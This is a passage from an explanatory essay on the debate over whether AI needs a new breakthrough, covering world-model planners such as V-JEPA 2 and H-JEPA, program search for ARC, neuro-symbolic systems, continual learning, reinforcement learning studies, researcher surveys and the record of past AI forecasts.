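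One known difference is that the robot had help. For picking and placing, the researchers divided the task into stages by supplying pictures of the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place. The software switched from one picture to the next after a fixed number of steps. Although the labs were unfamiliar to the system, the researchers tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well. The position matters because the system has to infer from the image which way a movement will take the arm, and this is ambiguous if the robot's base is out of view.

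The system's predictions were accurate enough to guide a robot, but not exact. In one reaching task, the movement it rated best went in the right direction but only about half as far as the correct one. A robot can recover from this kind of error by taking a new picture after each movement, but it can't recover as easily if it squeezes a glass too hard.

Meta ran these trials on its own system. Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026), in *FF-JEPA*, judge that such planning takes too much computation and works too poorly for long tasks, and note that a picture of the goal isn't always available. They were proposing an alternative, so they had a reason to stress the faults, but Assran and colleagues acknowledge much the same limits. Errors build up when the predictor works from its own earlier predictions, and the number of possible sequences to search grows quickly with the length of the task.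 The pick-and-place trials took 18 steps. If a robot had just ten possible movements at each step, a task of that length would have 10^18 possible sequences.

### Planning at several time scales

People plan a walk to the station in broad stages, not individual muscle contractions. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to robots by combining a model that predicts over long intervals with one that predicts over short ones. A real arm given only a picture of the final result succeeded at 70% of pick-and-place tasks, compared with 0% for a single-level model. At least for this task, the software found the intermediate stages itself. In simulated mazes with unfamiliar layouts, success rose from 44% to 83%.

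In October 2026, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026), in *H-JEPA*, went further and gave each time scale its own encoding. French Tech Journal (2026) describes the paper, whose authors also include researchers at New York University, Brown University and Inria, as clearly tied to AMI Labs, unlike most earlier work by the company's staff. The system works as follows:

1. Level 1 encodes the individual camera images.
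2. Level 2 encodes every second state from level 1 and combines the actions in between into one larger action. Level 3 does the same with level 2, so one of its steps covers four at level 1.
3. Level 3 plans a rough route to the goal. The first state that it predicts becomes the target for level 2.
4. Level 2 plans towards that target in the same way and passes its own first predicted state down to level 1, which outputs the motor commands.

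The main test was a simulated maze for a four-legged robot called the ant. The ant's legs swing back and forth many times while its position changes little, so their pose is hard to predict far ahead. Probes showed that the higher levels had lost much of the information about leg pose but still contained the ant's position. The ant reached its goal in 18% of tasks with one level and 73% with three.

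Most of the improvement required both planning at several levels and giving each level its own encoding. At level 1, the distance between encodings hardly changed until the ant was close to its goal, so it gave the search little guidance. The distance at higher levels rose more smoothly along the corridors, but using level 3's distance without planning at several levels produced only 22% success. When all three levels planned but shared a single encoding, the ant succeeded little more than half as often as with H-JEPA.

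Two later papers tested the same kind of hierarchy as a baseline for planners of their own, which gave them no reason to make it look good. *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports 67.6% success for H-JEPA on standard ant-maze tasks and 74.7% on unseen ones. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) reports somewhat lower figures for planning by gradient descent, the search method that H-JEPA uses:

| Test | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
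|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, H-JEPA paper | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| Ant maze, *WARP-JEPA* | 45% | 59% | 62% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block, *WARP-JEPA* | 41% | 15% | 0.1% |

The result for the maze therefore holds up fairly well, but the table shows that extra levels can ruin performance on another task. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern with the block and suspect that the training data is the cause. A model with more levels needs longer recordings, and many recordings of the block are short, so their four-level model could use only 14% of the steps available to the single-level one.

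### When the encoder discards the robot

The maze always looked the same, with a fixed camera and background. Zhang and colleagues also tried their method on Droid, where the room, lighting and objects change from one recording to the next. The single-level model, trained only to predict, scored zero.

It failed because an encoder can make prediction easy by keeping information about the room, which stays the same throughout a recording, and discarding the arm, which moves. On Droid, 75% of the variation in the encodings was between recordings, compared with 28% in a simulated task where the scene barely changed from one recording to the next. The penalty against identical encodings doesn't prevent this, because encodings of different rooms are already spread out.

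The researchers fixed the problem by adding a loss that trained the network to infer, from two successive encodings, the action taken between them. It can't do this if the encodings leave out the arm. With this loss, the two-level H-JEPA planned better than the single-level model and needed less computation. But the researchers tested the plans without running them on a robot, by comparing each planned path with the human operator's. On their scale, 0% means staying still and 100% means copying the operator exactly. A good plan that took another route would score badly, and the scale doesn't measure whether the gripper would have held the object.

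LeCun's principle of ignoring unpredictable details can't by itself separate the details that matter from those that don't. A candle's flicker and a child's hand reaching for the glass are both hard to predict, but the hand is very relevant and the flicker usually isn't. Randall Balestriero, a co-author of H-JEPA, says in the overview by 蒋 that the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the abstractions are useful. The Droid result does support another part of LeCun's case, that a learner needs to know about actions and their effects, because watching was not enough without information about what the robot did.

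### Worlds made of pixels

Other developers predict pixels despite the computation required. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates interactive video from a text prompt, letting a user walk around in a scene. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, announced that it ran at 24 frames a second and stayed consistent for "a few minutes". Genie 4 followed on October 27, 2026, with sound and the option to type in changes while the simulation runs. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model* reports that it keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double its predecessor's limit, which suggests that Genie 3 stayed consistent for less time than announced.

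Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* lists object permanence among the model's weaknesses, especially in longer simulations. Object permanence means that things continue to exist when out of view, so a glass should still be on the table when the camera turns back. The model is also weak at simulating several people or agents who affect one another.

Errors of this kind matter less in a game than in training a robot. TechTalks' *Why generative world models aren’t ready for real-world applications* (2025) objected that people in Genie 3 sometimes appeared to walk backward, and that an agent can't learn correct behavior in an unreliable simulation. A robot that practiced in a simulated kitchen where wet glasses never slip would learn to hold them too loosely. In Google DeepMind's demonstration of Genie 4, the company's language model, Gemini 4 Argon, plans a robot task, but the demonstration includes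 no figures for how a real robot performs after training in simulation.

Assran and colleagues compared the two approaches on a real arm in one of their labs. They adapted Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, to predict the results of the arm's movements, and used it for planning. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement and never picked up and placed an object. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds, although it evaluated ten times as many candidate movements, and it picked up and placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%. This favors LeCun's approach, but Meta adapted the competing model itself and knew of no earlier attempt to control a robot with it.

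The approaches also overlap more than the debate suggests. DeepMind's Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft, then improved by practicing inside its own model of the game until it could mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions. Danijar Hafner, who leads the project, says it learns from pixels but predicts in an abstract space. He doubts that a representation of the world should be as compressed as LeCun wants.

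World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts such systems by what they produce. Its lead author is Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who co-founded the company, and Li defines three types:

| Type | Output | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|
| Renderer | Pixels for people to look at | The picture looks convincing |
| Simulator | The state of the scene, which people and programs can calculate with | Shapes and motions are physically correct |
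| Planner | Actions | The agent reaches its goal |

TMTPost's *李飞飞万字长文刷屏*, which reprints the essay, uses a generated drone flight to show the danger of confusing the first two. The city looks flawless from above but falls apart when the camera moves through the streets below. Li considers simulators the most important of the three, a view that suits her company, World Labs, which makes software that generates three-dimensional scenes. V-JEPA 2 with its search procedure is a planner under this scheme. It predicts intermediate states, but not in a form that an engineer could measure or correct.

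### Tests of everyday physics

Psychologists study what infants know about objects by showing them impossible events, such as a toy that vanishes behind a screen, and measuring whether they look longer. Tests of intuitive physics such as IntPhys 2 adapt this idea to AI, using videos that are alike except that some show something impossible. A system that predicts well should make larger errors on the impossible ones. The system doesn't need to know any words to take the test, but unusual camera work can also cause large errors.

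Assran and colleagues also report that V-JEPA 2, with a small additional network trained on top, named the action in 77.3% of clips of people handling objects, compared with 74.3% for the first V-JEPA, the best earlier model in their comparison. In a test with cooking videos, the system had to predict what the cook would do one second later. The right action was among its five best guesses 39.7% of the time, averaged over the kinds of action, compared with 27.6% for the previous best model. Its accuracy fell for predictions further ahead. Some of its wrong guesses were sensible, since a person would also find it hard to tell whether a cook is about to put down the tea or the spices.

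The researchers also connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model so that it could answer questions about videos. It scored 44.5% on MVP, a test of physical understanding. The questions come in pairs about nearly identical videos with different correct answers, and a pair counts only if the system gets both right, so guessing between two options would give 25%. The pairing blocks many shortcuts, because a system can't get both answers right by relying only on what the videos share. The system had learned something about physical events, but it still failed on more than half of the pairs.

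Scores like these are hard to compare across laboratories. According to Science and Technology Daily's *世界模型* (2026), the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence reviewed 102 public benchmarks for robots, world models, self-driving cars and drones and found them fragmented and disconnected from practice. Some organizations that built benchmarks were also competing on them.

Company announcements are even weaker evidence. In November 2026 the Chinese company Shengshu released Motubrain 2.0, and Science and Technology Daily reports that a robot using it can watch a video of a person doing an unfamiliar task and then attempt that task without retraining. The article gives no success rate, so we can't tell whether Motubrain 2.0 improves on the 65% to 80% that V-JEPA 2 achieved with a box and a cup.

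### Is this still statistical prediction?

A JEPA learns by statistical prediction, as a language model does. World Labs describes the difference as one of subject, with language models learning the statistical structure of text and world models that of space and time. If statistical prediction could never lead to understanding, JEPA would be no better off than ChatGPT. LeCun's case has to rest on more specific differences:

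| | Language model after pretraining | V-JEPA 2 with its planner |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Text | Video, then recordings of a robot arm |
| Target of prediction | The next token, which the text supplies | An encoding that the system has learned |
| Role of actions | Part of what the text describes | A separate input to the predictor |
| Choice of action | The software picks a likely continuation | The software compares the predicted results of many actions |

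Some accounts of understanding require a connection to the things understood, and on those accounts the source of the data matters. Pixels and recorded movements come closer to the grounding in perception that Harnad asked for. But V-JEPA 2 never moved an arm during training. It learned from records of what human operators did, much as a language model learns from reports of experiments, and it couldn't try movements missing from the records.

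The last row of the table is the strongest point in LeCun's favor. Researchers had to edit Othello-GPT's internal activity to establish that it used its representation of the board. No such experiment is needed to show that V-JEPA 2 uses its predictions, because the planner calculates every movement from them. But this doesn't guarantee that the encodings contain the right things, as the missing arm showed.

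That advantage comes from the search procedure, though, and language models can make predictions that a search could use. Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that next-token prediction can teach different skills depending on the text. A model has to predict the effect of an action to continue "She let go of the glass, and ...", infer an action from its effect to continue "The glass lay in pieces under the shelf, because someone had ...", and choose an action to continue "To get the glass down safely, she first ...". Pretraining data includes many passages of all three kinds, and developers can further strengthen these skills by letting the model act and training it on the results.

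Language models reason correctly about many physical situations. The chatbot's explanation of the falling glass was long-winded, but potential energy and stress waves are part of why a glass breaks. Google DeepMind used a language model to plan the robot's steps in its Genie 4 demonstration. The Sociable goes too far when it asserts that a language model has "no internal model of gravity, friction, or object permanence". That is a claim about the network's internals, and the orbit experiments support only the narrower claim that a network can predict motion very well without applying the law of force behind it.

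The critics have a stronger case about performance. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says that language models often go wrong on questions about maps and physical scenes. And a correct description of how to grip a wet glass isn't enough to grip one, because it leaves out most of what the fingers need to do. Data on these movements are scarce. Zhu Jun, Shengshu's founder, compares the available data to a pyramid, with vast amounts of internet video at the base and, at the top, very few records of real robots handling things.

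According to the overview by 蒋, Mitchell also complains that "world model" has come to stand for whatever current AI lacks, although nobody has settled what such a model should represent or whether an internal picture of physical reality would produce general intelligence. Zhu Zhihui notes in an introduction that people can regard even a system that simply chooses actions as containing an implicit world model. If the term covers everything from Genie to a chatbot, the statement that AI needs a world model can't be wrong. A testable claim would name the situation, the actions and the required accuracy. It might say, for example, that a system trained on video and robot recordings will correctly predict, nine times out of ten, whether a gripper drops a wet glass in kitchens it has no data from, and that a language model of the same size will not.

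Mitchell expects real improvements from compact models that can simulate the world, but thinks general intelligence requires much more, including metacognition, a system's knowledge of what it knows and how sure it is. V-JEPA 2's predictor outputs a single expected encoding for each movement, with no estimate of how far off it might be. A person who can't tell whether a glass is wet will usually grip it more carefully, but this planner has no measure of uncertainty that would lead it to do the same.

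## What other breakthroughs are proposed, and is one needed?

LeCun wants to change what AI systems predict. Other researchers would change where a system's data come from, how it infers a rule from a few examples, whether it applies rules exactly, or whether it keeps learning after release. Some researchers think no further breakthrough is needed, because prediction or reinforcement learning has already supplied what the critics ask for.

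### Learning from an agent's own experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a system which imitates people can't discover what no person knows. An AI trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, and Silver and Sutton want agents to do the same.

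One proposal would change AI agents in four ways. An agent would learn over months or years instead of starting over with each conversation. It would act through software, sensors and laboratory equipment as well as through dialogue. Its rewards would come from the results of its actions, and it would plan with a world model that it keeps correcting from its own experience.

The change in rewards matters most to their argument. Suppose an assistant invents a cake recipe. In much current training, an expert would read the recipe and rate it, so the assistant would learn to avoid good recipes that experts underrate. Silver and Sutton would have someone eat the cake and report how it tasted. For a goal such as "improve my fitness", a second network would combine measurements of heart rate, sleep and steps into a reward, and the user's satisfaction would adjust the combination over time. The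 adjustment is necessary because a drug can lower the resting heart rate without making anyone fitter, but it works only if the user notices the problem.

Their best example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated another 100 million by working with a program that checks proofs. But that program checks each proof exactly and almost instantly, and a failed attempt uses only computing time. At one a week, 100 million laboratory experiments would take 1.9 million years.

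Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier reinforcement learning agents mastered games but did not progress to open-ended problems with unclear rewards. They think agents can now tackle such problems because they can use computers and reason in language. Zhu cautions that attempts in the real world are rarely easy to make and undo, and that learning from scratch by trial and error may take too many resources.

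Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, described another difficulty in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). A model may take hundreds of thousands of steps before it receives a single score, which training then applies to every step. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was. Sutskever expects it to help to use value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going while it is still underway. Similarly, a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends. He also thinks a system without value functions could learn the same things, only more slowly, so value functions alone would make learning more efficient but would not be a qualitative shift.

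Silver has since left DeepMind to pursue the idea. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, reportedly raised about $1 billion in its first funding round, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026). The funding reflects investors' confidence but is not a research result.

### Searching for programs that fit a few examples

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. A model that needs a million examples of a task can therefore be very skilled at it without being very intelligent. He thinks deep learning lacks a way to put together a new procedure for a new task from a handful of examples. He proposes searching for a short program that reproduces the examples, using a neural network to guide the search.

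Suppose that the first three rows of this table are the examples, and the search has found two programs:

| Input | Correct output | Program A: take the first number | Program B: take the largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5, 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 9, 2, 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4, 8, 6 (new pair) | 8 | 4 | 8 |

Both programs fit the first three pairs. If the programming language has the operations "sort from largest to smallest" and "take the first", program A needs one operation and program B needs two. A search that prefers shorter programs would choose A, which would fail on the fourth pair. Program B works exactly on lists of any length.

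Four pairs don't prove that B is right either, because the rule "take the largest number, unless the list contains 13" also fits them all. The search excludes such rules by preferring short programs. This preference is its inductive bias, and a researcher can state it in one line, while a neural network's inductive bias is much harder to discover.

The main difficulty is the number of possible programs. With 20 operations to choose from, there are 400 programs of two steps and about 10 trillion of ten steps. A computer that tests a million programs a second would need nearly four months to try all the ten-step ones. If a neural network could narrow the choice to three operations at each step, only 59,049 would remain. But if the right operation is among those three 90% of the time, the chance that the remaining programs include the right one is 35%.

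In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had GPT-4o, a language model, write about 8,000 candidate Python programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, then selected among them by running them on the puzzle's examples. He reported solving about half of a public set of puzzles, while GPT-4o answering directly solved fewer than one in ten. The model was the same, so the improvement came from the method around it. The method works because a computer can check exactly whether a program reproduces a grid puzzle's examples. Nobody knows a short program that tells a cat from a dog in a photograph, so Chollet's approach still needs neural networks for perception.

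Reasoning models have since overtaken these systems on ARC without an explicit search for programs. When OpenAI's o3 did very well on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024, Chollet called it a surprising and important step. He suggested that o3 in effect searches for programs, which take the form of reasoning steps written in natural language. OpenAI hasn't published enough about o3 for outsiders to test this. If trying several lines of reasoning always counts as program search, the success of systems that do so isn't much evidence for his particular proposal.

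### Joining neural networks to symbolic reasoning

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s that neural networks are poor at applying a rule to every possible value. In an early experiment, he trained a simple network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. Given an odd number such as 1111, it tended to answer 1110. A one-line program that returns whatever input it receives can't make this mistake. Today's networks are far larger, but Marcus thinks their errors in unfamiliar cases have a similar source.

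He favors neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, published in 2024, is a clear example. A program derives everything that follows from a geometry problem, using fixed rules because each step must be right. If it gets stuck, a language model suggests an extra point or line to add to the diagram, a choice for which there is no reliable rule. The program then starts deriving again. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier method.

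According to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's panel report *Future of AI Research* (AAAI (2025)), the advantage of formal reasoning is that it guarantees a true conclusion when it applies sound rules to true premises, while a language model's reasoning is only plausible. Formal reasoning doesn't guarantee that the premises are true. A computer can check every step from "this drug lowers blood pressure" to a recommendation, but it can't check this way whether the drug lowers blood pressure.

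Sutton made the best-known objection, the "bitter lesson", in a 2019 essay. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarizes it as the claim that researchers keep building their own intuitions into AI, but methods that rely on massive computing power and little built-in knowledge keep overtaking that approach. Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad offer some support. In 2024, people had to translate the problems into the formal language Lean for AlphaProof, which took up to three days on some of them. Keller and Eisenmann report that language models reached gold-medal level in 2025. Google DeepMind's system did so by writing ordinary mathematical prose within the contest's time limit.

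Marcus replies that developers have made the leading systems neuro-symbolic without admitting it, since these systems write and run programs to work out their answers. The label fits a chatbot that sends a sum to a calculator, but it also makes his position harder to refute, because developers attach such tools to nearly every model. Silver and Sutton count AlphaProof as a success for learning from experience, although its rewards come from a symbolic proof checker. AlphaProof depends on both learning and symbolic checking, so its success doesn't show which deserves the credit.

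### Learning after deployment

A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after release, so it can use new information only while the text is in its context. A new employee who hears that the company never ships on Fridays will still know it a month later. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that this limitation is one reason AI agents can't yet work as an employee does, and that fixing all the problems would take about a decade. The AAAI panel also lists this limitation, along with weak long-term planning and the lack of a structured memory for past events, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

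Sutskever goes further and would define superintelligence by the ability to learn. He imagines releasing something like a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who knows little and then learns to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel added that copies of such a system could learn different jobs at the same time and then merge what they had learned, which people can't do.

The obvious method, continuing to train the model on new material, tends to destroy old knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its output is w times its input. The first lesson is that 1 should give 3, so training sets w to 3. The second lesson is that 2 should give 10, so training moves w to 5, and the model now gives 5 for an input of 1. A model with two parameters could satisfy both lessons by computing 7 times the input minus 4, but training on the second lesson alone does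 not favor that solution. Researchers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training or by penalizing changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks.

In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model to write its own training material. The model reads a passage, writes out facts that follow from it, and trains on them. It later answered 47.0% of questions correctly without rereading the passages, compared with 33.5% when it had trained on the passages alone. But as the model learned more passages in sequence, its answers about the earlier ones got worse.

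An agent can also keep notes in a file and read them when it needs them, as in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Some developers think that longer contexts and better notes will remove the need to change the model's parameters. That seems plausible for a fact, such as the rule about Fridays, but less so for a skill that takes practice, such as judging which of a company's customers are about to leave. Permanent changes also have a practical drawback, because the parameters in use six months after release are different from the ones that were tested before it.

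### Does good prediction already require understanding?

Sutskever made the best-known case for prediction in March 2023, when he told Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, argued the same year that a system has to understand a sentence to predict its next word really well. The reasoning runs like this:

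1. Text has the regularities it has because of the people who wrote it and the world they wrote about.
2. No model can store every regularity separately, so it has to compress them.
3. The most compact description of the regularities is a description of what produced them.
4. A model that predicts well enough must therefore represent people's thoughts and the world around them.

In another conversation that year, Sutskever gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective names the murderer on the last page. A model has to have followed the clues to give that name a high probability.

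The example also shows where the argument can fail. Suppose the novel has eight suspects and 100,000 tokens. A model that guesses at random among the suspects has a loss of ln 8 = 2.08 on the name, and one that solves the crime has a loss near zero. Averaged over the whole book, solving the crime lowers the loss by about 0.00002 per token, so a model can predict novels very well without being able to solve the murders in them. Defenders of prediction can answer that the same reasoning helps with many other tokens and that training covers a great many books. Those gains may add up, but the argument doesn't show that they do in a model of a given size.

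The third step is also open to doubt. The best description of the data isn't necessarily the deepest. In the orbit experiments, the network that predicted best had learned Kepler's ellipses, not Newton's force. And if two different worlds produce the same data, as the switch and the hidden timer did, even perfect prediction can't reveal which is real.

Psychologists' tests offer some evidence on whether models represent people's thoughts. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 study by Kosinski, in which a research assistant wrote 40 new stories about people with false beliefs, so that no model could have memorized them. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do. In a standard story, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and so believes that it contains chocolate. In 2023, Ullman made the bag transparent and found that GPT-3.5 often still attributed the false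 belief, although the person could see the popcorn. Pi and colleagues later found that many such errors disappeared when the story spelled out what the change implied, such as that someone can see into a transparent bag. The errors therefore came partly from missing these implications rather than from failing to reason about beliefs. All these models are old now, and the results support a modest version of Sutskever's claim, in which prediction produces some representation of other minds, with gaps that are hard to foresee.

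He went further and concluded that a model which has learned how people's characteristics shape what they do could work out how someone much wiser than any real person would behave, and so surpass the people it learned from. Silver and Sutton think imitation alone is unlikely to reach superhuman ability in important fields. No writings by the imagined wise person exist to check the model's guess against, so a wise answer and one that merely sounds wise would have the same loss in training. Telling them apart requires a test outside the text, such as an experiment or a proof checker.

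### Did reinforcement learning already bring the shift?

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Since then, developers have put more and more computing power into reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Some researchers regard this as the breakthrough, because training now rewards success instead of resemblance to existing text. Others think it mainly makes models more reliable at using what they already learned in pretraining.

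A common way to test this is to give a model many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 - (1 - p)^k. Here are invented figures for two problems:

| | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, success per attempt | 5% | 60% |
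| Problem 2, success per attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average success with one attempt | 3.5% | 30% |
| Average success within 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants one answer. But it can't solve any problem that the original model couldn't, and it can no longer solve problem 2.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). The models trained by reinforcement learning did better in mathematics and programming with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when both had hundreds of attempts. Shao and colleagues found similar evidence in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) when they rewarded one of Alibaba's Qwen models at random, whether or not its answers were right. Its score on a set of math problems rose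 by about 21 percentage points, compared with about 29 with correct rewards. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so most of that improvement must have come from something already in the model. However, models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards, and other researchers suspect that the Qwen model had seen the test problems in pretraining.

Counting any success in hundreds of attempts can reward lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions to check that the reasoning was sound. They also found the same pattern in programming, where guessing correctly is very unlikely, so luck explains only part of their result.

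The best direct evidence on the other side is Nvidia's *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu, Diao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model for much longer than was usual, on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original failed at no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original was weakest, which is hard to explain if training only brings out existing skill. But the original had already learned from a stronger model's written reasoning, so the experiment doesn't isolate what reinforcement learning adds to pretraining alone.

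Reinforcement learning can, in principle, create new abilities. AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, began with only the rules and, as Silver and Sutton point out, discovered strategies that changed how people play chess and Go. Language models start from human text, and the early studies may have stopped training too soon or used too few kinds of problem. The 2026 scores in mathematics and on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that newer systems can do much more than the 2025 models in these experiments. But companies changed pretraining, reinforcement learning and tools together, so the scores don't show which of these changes was responsible.

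Whether this was a qualitative shift also depends on the account of understanding. If a model's chance of finding a proof rises from one in a billion to 60%, it has in practice gained an ability, and an ability-based account should count that as a qualitative shift. On a model-based account, the change is much smaller if the model could already produce the steps of the proof.

Sutskever had a different worry, that what models learn from this training doesn't carry over well to other tasks. He gave the example of a model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first when asked to fix the second. He compared models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins, but may have a less successful career than one who did well after 100 hours. He suspects that developers choose training problems that resemble the tests on which they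 want good scores. His evidence was anecdotal and from 2025, but his explanation could be tested by checking whether models improve much faster on tests that resemble their training problems than at work that doesn't.

### What researchers believe, and who has changed position

The AAAI panel surveyed the association's community between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Of the 475 respondents, 76% thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. About 67% of respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, roughly a fifth were students, and 53% were in North America.

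Most respondents therefore expected something new to be needed, though not necessarily a breakthrough in the sense used here. The wording leaves open whether reinforcement learning on reasoning, then a few months old, counts as a current approach or a new one. The sample isn't representative of the people who build the largest models. Respondents also chose which topics to answer questions about, so opinions on any one topic may come from those who care most about it.

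The answers on symbolic methods have the same limitation, since only a little over 55% of the sample, or about 260 people, took the questions on reasoning. Of these, 61.8% said that human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques used to be symbolic. Yet only 23.7% thought that a process must use a formal system to count as reasoning, and 37.4% thought that it must guarantee correct results. Many respondents apparently see symbolic methods as a practical way to reach human-level reasoning rather than as part of its definition.

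These opinions are also old for this field. The respondents gave them before language models reached gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad and more than a year before the 2026 results. Answers to the same question today might shift in either direction, because newer systems are much more capable but also rely more on methods other than plain scaling.

Sutskever is the most prominent researcher whose emphasis has changed. In November 2025 he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research, "just with big computers". He doubted that systems 100 times larger would transform everything, because models generalize far worse than people. He takes it as a sign that people have a better way of learning that they learn mathematics and programming quickly, even though evolution can't have prepared them for either. He said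 he had ideas about this way of learning but wouldn't disclose them. A few days later, according to The Decoder (2025), he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

His position changed less than it seems. In the 2023 interview he already thought it quite likely that the existing approach would not be the final form of AGI, and he expected the next one to combine older ideas. He also has a stake in this view, because Safe Superintelligence has raised $3 billion, much less than its larger rivals, and can compete with them only if new ideas matter more than size. Chollet moved in the opposite direction. In mid-2024 he regarded language models as a detour on the way to general intelligence, but by the end of that year he accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks as earlier GPT models could not.

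## How have earlier forecasts fared?

Chollet is one of many researchers whom AI has surprised. People have made confident forecasts about AI since the 1950s, and we can check the many that named a task or a date.

### Chess within ten years

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon gave a lecture in Pittsburgh that he had written with Allen Newell, and they published it the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). According to AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, they predicted, "Within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* quotes a contemporary who had laughed at the forecast because he "knew too much about chess". IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the lecture.

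Simon and Newell also made a much larger claim in the lecture, quoted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), that in "a visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive" with the range that people have worked on. They gave no date, so unlike the chess forecast, this claim can never strictly fail.

The wiki page *Douglas Hofstadter* reports that Hofstadter, who imagined the domino computer, predicted in 1979 that any program able to beat a grandmaster could also decide that chess was boring and that it preferred writing poetry. Deep Blue's victory also contradicted this prediction, since the program couldn't even play checkers.

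The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was the best-known early critic of such optimism. From the 1960s he argued that human skill and common sense don't consist of explicit rules, so programs built from rules would get stuck. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes his criticism as one of its five case studies. The kind of programs Simon and Newell had in mind never reached general intelligence, which supports Dreyfus. Deep Blue counts against him if he meant that explicit methods could never match an expert. Language models don't test his argument about rules, because they learn from examples rather than from rules someone wrote.

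### A test that statistics weren't supposed to pass

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) described a test meant to be fairer and harder to cheat than the Turing test. In one example, a trophy won't fit into a suitcase "because it's too big", and the test-taker must say what "it" refers to. The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "small" replaces "big". Such a pair of sentences is called a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. In his 1972 example, town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it.

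The designers meant the pairing to block shortcuts. A program that always picks the first thing mentioned gets only one sentence of each pair right, so it scores about 50% if the examiner chooses one of the two at random. The designers also rejected schemas that word associations could solve, such as one in which either a racecar or a school bus was "going so fast". They called the test "Google-proof" because a large collection of text would probably not help, and they thought it "wildly implausible" that statistical properties of "feared" and "advocated" could indicate who "they" were. They expected that a program would have to work out what was going on to do better than guessing.

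For several years the results seemed to support them:

| Date | Best result |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 58% in the only competition, on a related set of pronoun problems |
| 2018 | Systems based on BERT do no better than always giving the most common answer |
| May 2019 | 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences |
| November 2019 | 90.1% on the same set |

According to NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organizers of the 2016 competition awarded no prizes. Three years later, language models pretrained on large amounts of text and then trained further on similar problems scored close to the human level of about 95%.

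### Why the designers didn't conclude that the models understood

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan et al., 2022), two of the test's designers, Davis and Morgenstern, and their colleagues concede that they were wrong about the test. They had assumed that a machine would need common sense to solve the schemas because people use it to solve them.

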